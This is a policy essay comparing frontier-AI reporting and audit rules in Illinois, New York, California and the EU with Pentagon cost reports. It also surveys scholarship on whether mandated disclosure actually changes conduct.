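Illinois is the only state to require outside audits of frontier developers. Governor J.B. Pritzker signed the audit law, SB 315, on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), a law firm's guide for developers. The act takes effect in January 2027, but according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the framework and audit duties begin only in January 2028.

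The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires a large frontier developer to hire an independent auditor every year to check whether it has complied with the act's rules on frameworks, transparency reports and internal-use summaries. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the findings. The developer must provide all the materials the auditor reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of what it has published, but it may restrict note-taking and require auditors to read documents on its premises.

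The auditor must describe and explain any material departures from the requirements. It must also assess the developer's internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible for the framework have real authority. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the report, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the attorney general.

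The auditor is the independent verifier that the SAR process lacked, and one who looks closely at internal controls might also catch paper compliance. But the auditor does not judge whether the framework is strict enough. If a company's framework sets a capability threshold far too high and the company follows it, the auditor can truthfully certify compliance. The company also chooses and pays its auditor, so an auditor that wants next year's contract has a reason to be lenient even when its fee does not depend on the result.

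The internal-use summaries are again due every three months by default. The text allows another reasonable schedule "specified by the large frontier developer" and communicated in writing "with written updates, as appropriate and agreed upon by the Agency". The legislature probably meant that the agency must agree to the schedule, as in New York. But the text could also mean that the agency must agree only to the written updates, which would give developers nearly as much freedom as they have in California.

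Illinois has the same 72-hour and 24-hour deadlines for reporting incidents as New York, and the same maximum penalties. Failing to have the audit done counts as a violation. Developers must renew their disclosure statement every year, and the state's agency must begin annual reports to the legislature by January 2029.

Davis Wright Tremaine argues that the three laws amount to a de facto national standard because the largest developers operate in all three states. In *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative-leaning think tank, compares the laws and calls mandatory transparency the right starting point because AI changes faster than prescriptive rules can follow. Other states may pass similar laws. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* lists bills in Michigan and Massachusetts as further signs of a consensus on published safety frameworks.

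### The European Union

According to a commentary from George Washington University's Regulatory Studies Center, the three state laws together pull American regulation towards something comparable to the EU's AI Act. The resemblance is strongest in the rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The AI Act presumes a model is in this class if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure. Providers of these models must assess and reduce systemic risks, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents without undue delay, but the act sets no schedule for reports on risk.

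The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, sets the reporting schedule. Signing is voluntary. Companies that sign can use the Code to show that they comply with the EU AI Act, and others must show this in some other way. The Code's safety and security chapter requires signatories to have a framework much like California's and to assess it at least every 12 months. For each model with systemic risk, they must also send a "Model Report" to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The report sets out the company's risk assessment and its reasons for considering the remaining risk acceptable.

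A company must give the AI Office a Model Report when it puts a model on the market, and must update the report if it has reason to think its justification no longer holds. For its most capable models on the market, it must also send an update at least every six months. It can skip this update if the model's capabilities and uses have not changed, if it will release a more capable model within a month, or if the model is at least as safe as one it has already assessed. These exceptions serve the same purpose as the 15% exception in the SAR rules, but the company must judge whether they apply, whereas the Pentagon used a percentage.

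A company has two days to make an initial report of a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach such as the theft of model weights, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. In Europe, a company must therefore report a theft of weights even if nobody is hurt. The public sees less than in California, because signatories need to publish only summaries of their frameworks and Model Reports, and only when doing so is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

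The EU's fines are far larger than the American ones. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with €10 billion in turnover could be fined up to €300 million. The Commission can also demand documents and run its own evaluations of a model, powers that SB 53 does not give to Cal OES.

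### The federal quarterly report that never began

The United States came close to requiring periodic reports on frontier AI. In September 2024 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls, proposed quarterly reports from companies that were training models with more than 10^26 operations or planned to within six months, and from owners of very large computing clusters. The reports would have covered training plans, security measures, who held the model weights, and the results of tests in which experts tried to make the model behave dangerously. The bureau could then have sent follow-up questions. After filing a report, a company with no relevant activity in a later quarter would have had to confirm this, so that the bureau would not mistake a missing report for a lack of activity.

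The proposal relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law, and carried out part of President Joe Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. President Donald Trump revoked that order in January 2025, before the department had made the rule final, and the quarterly reports never started. Developers would have had to tell the government about training before it began, which none of the three state laws requires. A reporting duty that rests on an executive order can be easy to end, whereas ending the SAR took an act of Congress.

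### Voluntary reports and pending proposals

Some developers report more than the law requires. In February 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, revised its Responsible Scaling Policy and committed to publishing a risk report every three to six months. Each report is supposed to explain how its models' capabilities, the ways they could cause serious harm and the safeguards relate to one another. These reports are public, unlike the confidential summaries that go to Cal OES, and they keep the company's account up to date between releases. But Anthropic set this requirement itself and can change it. SB 53 would make the commitment enforceable only if the company included it in its frontier AI framework, and the company could later remove it by publishing a new version with a justification.

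The federal government has also relied on voluntary access. *Free to Build* (aicentral, 2026) describes a June 2026 executive order that places no obligations on developers but asks them to let the government examine new models for up to 30 days before wider release. An earlier draft reportedly had a 90-day window.

Anthropic's chief executive argues that voluntary measures are not enough, and on 30 November he published an outline for federal legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), a Greek news report, lists the outline's five rules. Companies would have to assess the risks of training models and using them internally, as well as the risks of releasing them. Government agencies or licensed third parties would test the models. Evaluators would work inside the companies, with access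 similar to employees'. A company would wait 60 to 90 days before using a more capable model to improve future ones. The government could block training or deployment if a model's capabilities passed certain limits without a matching improvement in safeguards.

As InfoCom describes these rules, the assessments and the waiting period follow events in a model's development, and none of the rules relies mainly on a report due at fixed intervals. The evaluators would provide standing "police patrol" oversight and could see problems that a company had left out of its written summaries. The power to block would attach a consequence to their findings, which the state laws do not do. Anthropic has already adopted some of this and plans to test a 14-day wait, much shorter than the one Amodei wants in law. *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (Common Dreams, 2026) quotes critics who think the plan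 is too weak. One of them, Representative Greg Casar, has a bill with Senator Bernie Sanders that would ban AI too powerful for humans to control instead of requiring reports on it.

Other federal bills would keep reporting or verification but change who is in charge of it. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. According to DLA Piper (2026), the federal government would license independent organisations that large developers would hire to audit them. For three years, the draft would also stop states from enforcing laws that specifically regulate model development, according to aicentral, which could suspend much of SB 53 and its counterparts. In July the two representatives introduced the Frontier Act. *This California Republican has a plan for controlling AI* (2026), a Los Angeles Times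 commentary, calls it the strongest federal proposal so far but expresses doubt that it will pass easily.

A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would require developers to give the Energy Department detailed information before they deploy a model. Reason's *Democrats and Republicans Both Want To Regulate AI* (2026) criticises the bill as a deterrent to innovation. Senator Maria Cantwell has proposed her own framework. Londono (2026), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, a response from the libertarian Cato Institute, argues that a federal law is useful only if it overrides state laws, because a patchwork of rules is costly and confusing. Amodei instead wants a federal minimum that states can exceed. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reports that legislation has largely stalled but that this could change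 when Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027.

### The intervals compared

| Report | Where | When it is due | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework review | California; New York from 2027; Illinois from 2028 | At least yearly; material changes within 30 days | Public sees the framework and any changes |
| Transparency report | California, New York, Illinois | By the time a new or substantially modified model is deployed | Public |
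| Internal-use risk summary | California | Every three months, or on a reasonable schedule the developer sets | Cal OES, in confidence |
| Internal-use risk summary | New York | Every three months, or on a schedule the office agrees to | Financial services office, in confidence |
| Internal-use risk summary | Illinois | Every three months, or on another schedule, probably with the agency's agreement | Emergency management agency, in confidence |
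| Incident report | California | 15 days; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | Cal OES; an appropriate authority for the 24-hour report |
| Incident report | New York, Illinois | 72 hours; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | State overseers; an appropriate authority for the 24-hour report |
| Independent audit | Illinois from 2028 | Yearly | State and public, with redactions |
| Disclosure statement | New York; Illinois | Every two years; yearly | State overseer |
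| Framework assessment | EU Code | At least every 12 months | AI Office |
| Model Report | EU Code | At release; at least every six months for the most capable models, with exceptions | AI Office |
| Serious incident report | EU Code | Two to 15 days, depending on the harm | AI Office |
| Commerce Department report | US proposal of 2024, never in force | Quarterly | Commerce Department |
| Risk report | Anthropic's voluntary policy | Every three to six months | Public |

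The intervals resemble those in defence, but the reports do not measure anything as consistently as a SAR did. Every SAR gave unit costs in dollars and compared the programme with an approved baseline, so a committee could see that a missile's cost had risen by 16% and Congress could write a law that took effect at 15%. AI has no agreed unit of catastrophic risk and no baseline shared by different companies, so a legislature cannot write an equivalent of the 15% rule until developers report on a common scale. Each developer chooses its own tests and writes its own thresholds, so two companies could test equally dangerous models, reach different conclusions and both comply with the law. A company can also raise a threshold from one year to the next. SB 53 would make it publish the change and a justification, but would not make it report its results against both the old threshold and the new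 one, as the Pentagon had to do when it revised a programme's original baseline.

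## Three views of what mandated reports achieve

AI reports lack a common measure, and how much that matters depends on what reports are supposed to achieve. Defenders of the SAR believe overseers can do very little without a regular, comparable record. Several scholars of disclosure and auditing believe legislatures often order documents because that is easier than solving the problem. Others hold that reports can work, but only where somebody's decisions depend on them.

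Some of these writers wrote about weapon programmes, while others studied the forms lenders give borrowers or employers' anti-discrimination policies. Some of their arguments therefore apply to defence and AI better than others.

### Reports make oversight possible

The Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, defended the SAR after Congress had voted to end it. POGO's *Axing Pentagon Cost Reports Threatens Acquisition Oversight* argues that Congress would lose a shared set of cost figures. Legislators and their staff could still look for a weapon's cost in budget documents, but they would have to work through a mass of paper and make thousands of calculations. Analysts can count that cost in many ways, so their totals would differ, and a programme's supporters could leave out whatever made it look expensive.

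POGO gives the example of the F-22 fighter, which the defence industry and the Air Force said cost $143 million per aircraft, while the figure in the SARs was $350 million. Differing definitions may explain part of the gap. The price of building one more aircraft excludes development money already spent, whereas the programme acquisition unit cost in a SAR includes it. A legislator deciding whether to buy another F-22 could reasonably want the lower kind of figure, but one who wants to know what the whole programme has cost per aircraft needs the higher kind. The SAR gave both legislators a figure with a fixed definition to compare with the advertised one.

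The reports also showed which parts of a programme were making it expensive. The Navy planned to fit its littoral combat ships, small warships for coastal waters, with interchangeable sets of equipment for different missions, called mission modules. POGO calls the plan a failure and says the SARs showed that the modules had added $7.6 billion to the total cost, an expense not visible in the price of the ships alone.

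In both examples, the SAR was useful because the law prescribed much of its contents. The Air Force had as much reason to make the F-22 look good in a SAR as in a press release, but in a SAR it could not choose which costs to count. Publication also helped because it let a group with no official role check the Air Force's claims.

The case for reporting on frontier AI draws on other industries. In September 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, an earlier AI safety bill, and asked three experts to lead a study of how the state should govern the technology. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which resulted from that study, describes two industries that hid what their own researchers knew. Tobacco companies' internal research confirmed that smoking was harmful, while the companies publicly stressed uncertainty. ExxonMobil's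 researchers modelled global warming with 63% to 83% accuracy, while the company publicly called such projections speculative. Bommasani and colleagues argue that governments which rely on what companies choose to reveal may learn about a danger too late to prevent much of the harm. They do not claim that AI companies have the same motives as the tobacco and oil companies.

One view is that governments should "trust but verify", which is also the reasoning behind California's SB 53. If developers disclose how they build, test and secure their models, governments can make better choices when they buy AI systems, write rules and assign their limited enforcement staff. For example, if disclosures showed that companies already take a precaution, the legislature might not need to require it.

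Companies' disclosures need verification because companies may mislead and can disclose only what they know. Outside evaluators are far more numerous than a developer's own testers, come from more varied backgrounds and need not depend on the developer for money. However, many developers' terms of service prohibit the tests that evaluators would want to run. Bommasani and colleagues therefore recommend legal protection for independent researchers alongside disclosure by companies. They expect that if the public can see verified information about safety practices, companies with weak practices will stand out and have a reason to improve.

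Reporting may be especially useful when legislators don't yet know what to regulate. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, which co-sponsored SB 53, told the San Francisco Public Press that transparency requirements are "evidence-generating policy". Nobody is sure which harms AI will cause, so the state collects information now to write better-targeted rules later. Bommasani and colleagues add that reporting need not be expensive, because companies already produce much of the information for their own use.

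POGO shows that a watchdog used SARs to contradict the Air Force's claims about the F-22, but it does not show that the reports changed a decision, such as by leading Congress to buy fewer aircraft or the Navy to give up its mission modules sooner.

The tobacco example also supports a less favourable view of disclosure. The first federal regulation of the industry, in 1966, required a single line on cigarette packets warning that smoking "may be hazardous to your health". Bommasani and colleagues explain that companies had lobbied for this line instead of a stronger warning, and that weak federal rules then overrode stronger state efforts. The minimal disclosure rule did great damage, as did the industry's secrecy.

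Bommasani and colleagues accept that transparency alone is not enough. A defender of reports can likewise say that they are necessary for oversight but not sufficient. Even that is a strong claim, because overseers can also get information from auditors, whistleblowers and the courts. Lawsuits eventually forced the tobacco companies to release their evidence, though only after decades of avoidable illness. A more defensible claim is that regular reports may bring out such information sooner, and without anyone having to sue.

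### Reports take the place of action

In *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure*, Ben-Shahar and Schneider (2010) argue that legislators have strong reasons to require disclosure whether or not it works. The two law professors studied rules that make lenders, doctors and sellers give people standard information before a decision. Such rules cost the government almost nothing. They appeal to people who want to protect consumers, and also to believers in free markets, because they leave prices and products alone. Companies seldom resist hard, since they prefer disclosure to stricter regulation. The US Senate passed the Truth in Lending Act of 1968, one of the best-known disclosure laws, by 92 votes to none.

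A legislator under pressure after a scandal can vote for disclosure and "be seen to have acted". Ben-Shahar and Schneider worry that legislators will then consider the job done and avoid the harder and more controversial work of designing a better rule. This substitution tends to reinforce itself, because new scandals create pressure for more disclosure while hardly anyone campaigns for less. When a disclosure rule fails, its supporters usually conclude that the form needs rewriting and don't count the failure against disclosure itself.

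A correct disclosure can also protect the company that makes it. A court may refuse to enforce an oppressive contract term if the seller hid it, but a seller that disclosed the term on the required form can say it hid nothing. A developer that described a danger in its published framework might argue that regulators and customers knew about it and did not object.

Ben-Shahar and Schneider's "accumulation problem" is that every disclosure competes with all the others for the reader's attention, but the people who design a new one consider it in isolation. *The Failed Reign of Mandated Disclosure* (2015), their summary of the argument in The Regulatory Review, gives the example of a mortgage form that the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a US regulator, had carefully simplified. The form did well in laboratory tests, but at an actual closing a borrower receives at least 50 forms, often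 more than a hundred pages in all, and no single agency has the authority to reduce the total.

Congress could easily have the same problem. A committee that orders a report on its own concern gets any benefit, but the extra reading falls partly on staff who have other reports to read. Although different committees receive different reports, an aide on a defence committee may still have far more to read than time allows.

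Michael Power's *The Audit Society* examines how auditing in Britain and North America has expanded since the early 1980s from finance into many other fields, such as medicine, the environment and teaching. Power, an accounting scholar, traces this growth to political demands for accountability and control. Organisations respond by formalising their work so that auditors have something to inspect, and auditors often examine their systems of control instead of the work itself. A school inspector, for example, may find it hard to judge whether children are learning but easy to check that every lesson has a written plan. Teachers then have a reason to write plans for the inspector, and the check reassures the public even though it may have little to do with how well anyone teaches.

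AI regulators could face a similar temptation. Cal OES would need rare expertise to judge whether a new model is dangerous, but almost anyone could check that a company's framework covers all ten subjects listed in SB 53. If the state checked only that, it would encourage paper compliance.

In *Working law*, Lauren Edelman finds a comparable pattern in American civil rights law. She starts from the fact that almost every company now has a policy against discrimination, yet women and minorities remain underrepresented, especially in senior jobs, and tend to earn less. The law is broad and ambiguous, so managers have had to work out what compliance means in practice, often by creating policies and programmes. Courts then began to treat the existence of these programmes as evidence of compliance, so companies had in effect helped to write the standard by which they were judged. Hetzler's review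 of the book, also titled *Working Law*, quotes Edelman's judgement that the programmes are often "little more than cosmetic compliance".

The publisher's page for *Working Law* (Edelman, 2016) quotes the legal scholar Kimberly Krawiec on three conditions that encourage this: ambiguous law, no clear measure of outcomes, and intermediaries who interpret the law for companies. Krawiec sees all three in financial regulation, and they also fit the new AI laws well. SB 53 lets developers report on a "reasonable" schedule, there is no agreed measure of catastrophic risk, and law firms already advise developers on compliance. If a court has to decide what is reasonable, it may look at what the largest developers do, which would let them influence the rule they are supposed to follow.

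The Pentagon reformers who wanted fewer reports were more concerned that reporting crowds out other work. POGO, which opposed them, says that Mac Thornberry made cutting the number of reports central to his plans to streamline weapons buying while he chaired the House Armed Services Committee from 2015 to 2019. Donald Rumsfeld, then secretary of defense, had led an attempt to end the SAR in 2004, and an advisory panel created by Congress later recommended that reporting requirements expire automatically. The case for automatic expiry is that staff who write reports could be managing programmes instead, and that Congress would have to decide whether it still wants a report rather than leaving the requirement in place after everyone has lost interest.

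POGO sees these efforts as a way to hide costs. That suspicion has some basis, since officials benefit when embarrassing figures go unreported. But it doesn't answer the complaint about workload, because a report that is inconvenient for the Pentagon can still be a poor use of its staff's time.

Critics of AI transparency laws think that California settled for reports after giving up on stronger measures. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53, calls the first a liability law and the second a transparency law, according to the United States Studies Centre's *Landmark laws for AI transparency*. SB 53 also became weaker as it moved through the legislature. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee described a version that would have required annual outside audits from 2030, to check whether developers were following their own safety protocols. The San Francisco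 Public Press reports that a late amendment removed the audits, even though outside assessment was a main recommendation of the study Newsom had commissioned. When the newspaper asked Wiener's office who had made individual changes and why, a spokesperson said the office could not answer.

SB 53 as a whole may not have replaced stronger action. Newsom had already vetoed a stronger bill, so the realistic alternative may have been no law at all. The argument that reporting replaced action is more persuasive for audits. Illinois enacted an audit requirement less than a year after SB 53, which suggests that one was politically possible, at least in another state.

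The industry's response to SB 53 also casts some doubt on the idea that companies welcome disclosure. Most companies that reacted to the bill were unenthusiastic, and Anthropic was the only large developer to support it publicly. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* reports that opponents complained, mostly in private, about needless paperwork, the exposure of trade secrets and a patchwork of state laws. They may have been bargaining for an even weaker bill, but they would have had less reason to object if they thought reporting was harmless.

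Even supporters of transparency share some of these concerns. Bommasani and colleagues use the term "transparency washing" for pursuing disclosure without any substantive improvement. They also warn that overly broad criteria for reporting incidents can bury important cases among trivial ones, and that overlapping systems can cause "reporting fatigue". The last two warnings are about incident reports, but periodic reports could easily cause the same problems. A developer that writes nearly the same summary every quarter will tire of it, and an official who has read eight such summaries may skim the ninth and miss the one paragraph that has changed.

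Ben-Shahar and Schneider's evidence on how consumers handle disclosures is weak evidence of how Congress handles reports, because committee staff have more practice and more help. A borrower faces a mortgage a few times in a lifetime with little training, while an aide who reads SARs every year learns what to look for and can telephone the programme office or ask GAO for help. Ben-Shahar and Schneider themselves accept that people who make a decision regularly become expert at it. Their arguments about legislators' incentives and competing demands on attention still apply well to Congress.

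In *TMI?*, a review of the book in which Ben-Shahar and Schneider developed their argument, Bubb (2015) objects to their proposed presumption against disclosure and favours finding out which disclosures work and why. Los Angeles's restaurant hygiene grades, for example, appear to have reduced food poisoning, while similar schemes in San Diego and New York did not. Ben-Shahar and Schneider take these failures as a sign of how hard accurate disclosure is, but Bubb thinks the inspections were badly designed and that the cities could improve them.

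Edelman and Power have received similar replies. *Political Economy and Working Law* (2019) argues that managers' versions of the law are not always harmful, and *Structure, Agency, and Working Law* (2019) asks when symbolic programmes might become effective. There might have been more discrimination without company policies, so its persistence does not show that they achieved nothing. Power has also qualified the bleakest reading of his thesis. His *Modelling the microfoundations of the audit society* (2019) concludes that auditing does not inherently damage what an organisation values and may enhance it. His *Twenty-five years of the audit society* (2024) responds to criticisms of the original book with his more recent work on how organisations create audit trails.

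### Reports work when something follows from them

A third group of writers asks what has to happen after a report arrives for it to do any good. The budget watchdog Taxpayers for Common Sense traces how this question emerged in Washington. In 1993 Congress required agencies to set goals and report whether they had met them, not just what they had spent or how many permits they had issued. Later laws added quarterly reviews, evaluation officers and plans for gathering evidence. GAO finds that managers now use performance information more than before. Congress has made less progress in basing its own decisions on the results. One observer of the 1993 law warned that it would remain "largely a paper exercise" without a stronger link to funding.

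Taxpayers for Common Sense also cites reports that led to savings. GAO reviews overlapping and fragmented programmes every year, and the government has saved an estimated $725 billion since 2011 by carrying out its recommendations. GAO estimates that carrying out the rest would save at least another $100 billion. Unlike SARs, these reviews recommend actions. But even good recommendations need someone with the power to adopt them. More than 30 federal agencies and at least 32 congressional committees have some part in wildfire recovery, so a report on the whole system has no obvious recipient.

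*Full Disclosure* (Fung, Graham and Weil, 2007) gives a more general account based on eighteen policies in the United States and elsewhere, including company accounts, nutrition labels and school report cards. Many of the policies were ineffective or made matters worse, often because the information was incomplete, incomprehensible or irrelevant to its intended users. A successful policy has to be accurate, keep ahead of companies' attempts to find loopholes and, above all, meet the needs of ordinary citizens.

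The Transparency Policy Project, the three authors' research group, considers a disclosure policy successful when people use the information in their routine decisions and the organisations that disclose it change their own routine decisions in response. With restaurant grades, for example, diners see a C in the window and eat somewhere else, and the owner notices the empty tables and cleans the kitchen. The policy fails if diners ignore the grade, if there is nowhere else to eat, or if the owner finds it easier to influence the inspector than to clean.

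For a SAR, the equivalent process would start with an accurate cost figure from the programme office. Committee staff would have to notice the figure before the committee settled the budget, and members would have to be willing to cut funds or attach conditions. Programme managers would then have to expect such a response and control their costs to avoid it. If each of these four steps had an 80% chance of success, independently of the others, the process would work only about 41% of the time (0.8⁴). The percentages are invented, but they illustrate how reporting can often fail even when no single step is especially weak.

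This account also helps explain why a law might attach a consequence to a reported figure. Under the Nunn-McCurdy law, the Pentagon must justify continuing a programme if its unit cost grows enough, so the process no longer depends on a busy aide noticing the number. SB 53 has no such step for summaries of risks from internal use, which Cal OES need not even review. As a remedy for transparency washing, Bommasani and colleagues propose making a concrete plan to analyse disclosures and base decisions on them, and publishing the disclosures so that journalists, researchers and others can press for a response.

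Cary Coglianese and David Lazer, in *Management-Based Regulation* (2003), consider a different way reports can help, in which much of the benefit comes from preparing the document. They studied regulation that requires companies to analyse their own risks, plan how to control them and document what they do, instead of requiring a particular technology or limiting the harm a company causes and letting it choose the method. Food safety rules often take this management-based approach. A fish processor has to identify where contamination could occur, decide how to prevent it at those points, and keep records showing that it did.

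Coglianese and Lazer think this approach is most useful when companies differ too much for one technical rule to suit them all and regulators cannot easily measure the results. Frontier AI fits both conditions, and SB 53's framework requirement follows much the same logic. Having to fill in the relevant part of the framework might lead a company to consider for the first time how to keep control of a model used in its own research, even if nobody at Cal OES read the result carefully.

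But companies can also write plans without acting on them. They have good reason to plan against risks to their own business, as a fish processor does with food poisoning, but less reason to spend money on risks that would fall mainly on other people. Where a company's interests diverge from other people's, the regulator has to check whether the plan is serious and whether anyone follows it, so it again needs time and expertise.

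Sceptics can object that this view is close to true by definition. If reports work when something follows from them, a supporter can explain every failure by saying that the follow-up was missing. Ben-Shahar and Schneider made a similar complaint about people who respond to each failed disclosure by redesigning it. To avoid this problem, someone has to say in advance which decision a report should influence and what would count as influence. A legislature could, for example, require a committee vote if a programme's unit cost rises by a certain percentage, and then see whether the votes ever change anything.

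Consequences also give the reporter a motive to distort the figures. A programme manager who loses money when costs pass 15% has a strong reason to find a way to report 14%. The risk is greater in AI, where the developer chooses the tests and sets the thresholds. A law that halted any model its developer rated dangerous would penalise developers for candour, and they might design tests that rarely produced that rating. Independent testing would reduce the problem but would cost much more than reading a report.

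POGO could object that this standard undervalues records that nobody needs straight away. Most SARs on healthy programmes gave Congress no reason to act, so it would be odd to call them failures because it didn't. They still provided a baseline against which later figures could look alarming. A fairer test is whether the overseer would have acted differently if the report had contained worse news.

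### Four questions that divide the views

The views differ in how much they depend on someone reading the reports. POGO's argument requires a reader, though not necessarily a member of Congress, since a journalist or watchdog can raise the alarm about a published report. Confidential reports, such as California's internal-use risk summaries, have very few possible readers, and the accumulation problem gives reason to expect that many reports go unread. Coglianese and Lazer's argument depends least on readers, because a company may learn something by writing the report.

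Ben-Shahar and Schneider differ from Woodside on whether overseers act on what they learn. They expect a legislature that has ordered disclosure to think its work is finished, while Woodside expects information gathered now to lead to better rules later. Both could cite SB 53 as support today. The law will help decide between them only if reports reveal a serious problem, because California would then either change it or leave it alone.

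Edelman and Power would expect reporting companies to produce better policies and records but change the work itself much less. Fung and colleagues would expect conduct to change where customers, investors or officials respond to the information and the organisation has something to lose. A well-written safety framework is consistent with both views, so the evidence has to come from the company's conduct.

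How often reports should be due depends on how quickly their subject changes. If reports are too far apart, overseers learn about a decision after it has become hard to reverse. Reports that come too often contain little new, so writers and readers stop paying attention. A fighter programme that takes twenty years may change little from one quarter to the next, whereas an AI developer could train a model, use it in its own research and replace it before an annual report was due.

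## What reports cost and whether they are delivered and read

Pentagon officials counted 513 new reporting requirements from Congress in fiscal 2000 and 1,429 in fiscal 2020, according to GAO's *Defense Management* (2022). The totals include both written reports and briefings, whether required by the law itself or requested by committees in the documents accompanying a bill. They don't measure the hours spent meeting these requirements, so they can't show whether reporting is crowding out other work.

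Few of the new requirements are for periodic reports, according to the breakdown by type in Kenney and Smith's *A Report on Reports* (2019). Both worked in the Pentagon's legislative affairs office, which manages its reports to Congress, and they wrote the paper in response to an order from Congress for a plan to standardise those reports.

| Fiscal year of the legislation | One-off | Event-triggered | Periodic | Total |
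|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 336 | 200 | 100 | 636 |
| 2014 | 466 | 261 | 69 | 796 |
| 2019 | 786 | 254 | 105 | 1,145 |

One-off requests more than doubled in ten years, while the number of new periodic reports hardly changed. Periodic reports still matter disproportionately, because the Pentagon must submit each one every year or quarter until the requirement expires or Congress repeals it. If Congress added 100 annual reports a year and never ended any, the Pentagon would owe 1,000 reports in the tenth year.

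### What the reports cost in staff time

Much of the work GAO describes takes place before anyone starts writing. Congress does not give the Pentagon a list of the reports it has ordered, so the legislative affairs office has to find them in the text of each year's defence bills and committee documents, which Kenney and Smith put at 4,000 pages or more. The requests use over 80 different terms, such as "notify", "assess" and "certify". Officials told GAO that identifying the requirements and assigning them to the right part of the department can take three to six months. Some reports are due within a year of the law's passage, so half the available time may be gone before they are assigned.

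The military departments and other Pentagon offices search the same legislation themselves instead of waiting. Officials in seven of the 11 offices that GAO interviewed said they could do this in days or weeks. The offices then argue about who should write which report. One office thought legislative affairs assigned more than 90% of reports correctly, but another contested between a quarter and a half of those it received. Once the offices settle an assignment, staff copy the details by hand from the central tracking system into their own, because the systems cannot exchange data.

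Kenney and Smith wrote that the number of reports had stretched headquarters staff and the tracking system "to the breaking point", and most of their proposed remedies depended on Congress. Katherine Yon Ebright, a lawyer at the Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, disagrees. She told Federal News Network, which covers the US government, that the center's junior staff had searched the same documents and that the job takes a week or two if someone makes it a priority. The seven offices' accounts to GAO support her. The months of delay seem to come more from how the Pentagon organises the search than from the number of reports. The armed services committees have since begun sending the Pentagon spreadsheets of the reports they have ordered.

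All this is wasteful, but the waste is in offices whose job is to handle correspondence with Congress. The Pentagon does not collect the data that could show whether reporting crowds out testing, design or supervision in weapon programmes. Since 2011 it has printed an estimated cost on the cover of every report, but the estimate leaves out the work of finding, assigning, tracking and delivering the report, and the department-wide review before it goes out. The officials responsible for the estimating tool warned GAO against using it to work out a total. The legislative affairs office does not regularly record how long each step takes, and it tracks lateness only when its leaders take an interest.

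People claim that reporting crowds out the Pentagon's other work more often than they measure whether it does. Even a reliable count of the hours spent on reporting would not show whether other work had suffered. GAO recommended that the Pentagon set performance measures and collect data for them, and the Pentagon agreed.

RAND, a research organisation that often works for the Pentagon, came closest to a direct test. Drezner, Raman and colleagues (2006), in *Measuring the Statutory and Regulatory Constraints on DoD Acquisition*, noted that most earlier studies had looked only at what compliance cost contractors. They designed a web-based tool for programme office staff and set out to find cases in which a law or regulation had taken time, money, capability or the attention of critical staff away from a programme. RAND published the results in *Measuring the Statutory and Regulatory Constraints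 on Department of Defense Acquisition* (2007). Programme staff did not spend "inordinate amounts of time" on compliance, contrary to what many people believed, and the researchers could not find any policy change that would save significant money or improve programme outcomes.

Reporting to Congress is only part of compliance, so if compliance as a whole did not take an inordinate amount of time, neither did the reports. But "inordinate" is a matter of judgement, and the study predates much of the growth in requirements.

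A later GAO survey, *Acquisition Reform* (2015), found a much heavier burden in the paperwork for milestones, the Pentagon's decisions on whether a programme may enter its next phase. On average, 24 programmes had each spent more than two years and 5,600 staff days on the documentation for their most recent milestone, equivalent to roughly a dozen people working full time for two years. Acquisition officials thought only about half of the requirements were of high value. Because these documents served the Pentagon's own decisions, abolishing every report to Congress would leave most of this work in place.

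Estimated savings from ending reports are also small. In 1995 Congress considered a bill to eliminate or modify more than 200 reporting requirements across the government. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Reexamination of Agency Reporting Requirements* (2013), the Congressional Budget Office, which estimates the cost of bills, expected savings of $2 million a year, or less than $10,000 per requirement. Agencies were already ignoring some of the requirements. Other reports reused generic text and took little time to update, and agencies would have kept collecting much of the information for their own purposes.

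A White House study two years earlier had put the cost of mandated reports at more than $100 million a year. The two figures cover different sets of reports and measure different things. The cost of producing a report includes money spent gathering data that the agency needs anyway, and ending the report does not save that money.

This evidence does little to show that reports to Congress have kept programme offices from managing weapons. It better supports the claim that the reports caused delay and duplicated effort at headquarters, such as the months the military departments spent certifying SARs.

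### Attempts to cut the number of reports

Congress has acted at least 11 times in the past century to end or change groups of reports across several agencies, according to the Congressional Research Service. It has to keep doing this because new reports replace the old ones. The Advisory Panel on Streamlining and Codifying Acquisition Regulations (2018), known as the Section 809 Panel, cites a 1978 GAO count in which recurring reports across the government rose from 377 in 1920 to 759 in 1970. GAO could not determine what the reports cost then either, because agencies gave very different figures for very similar reports.

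The lack of cost data has made reports harder to end. In a 1986 effort, Congress eliminated 71% of the reports for which agencies had made an adequate case for ending them, but only 10% of the rest. In 2003 the Pentagon asked Congress to end or modify 183 reports, and Congress rejected most of the list because the department could not show that the reports cost more than they were worth. This was reasonable, since each report had presumably seemed worthwhile to somebody and the Pentagon was asking Congress to give up information for a saving that nobody had measured.

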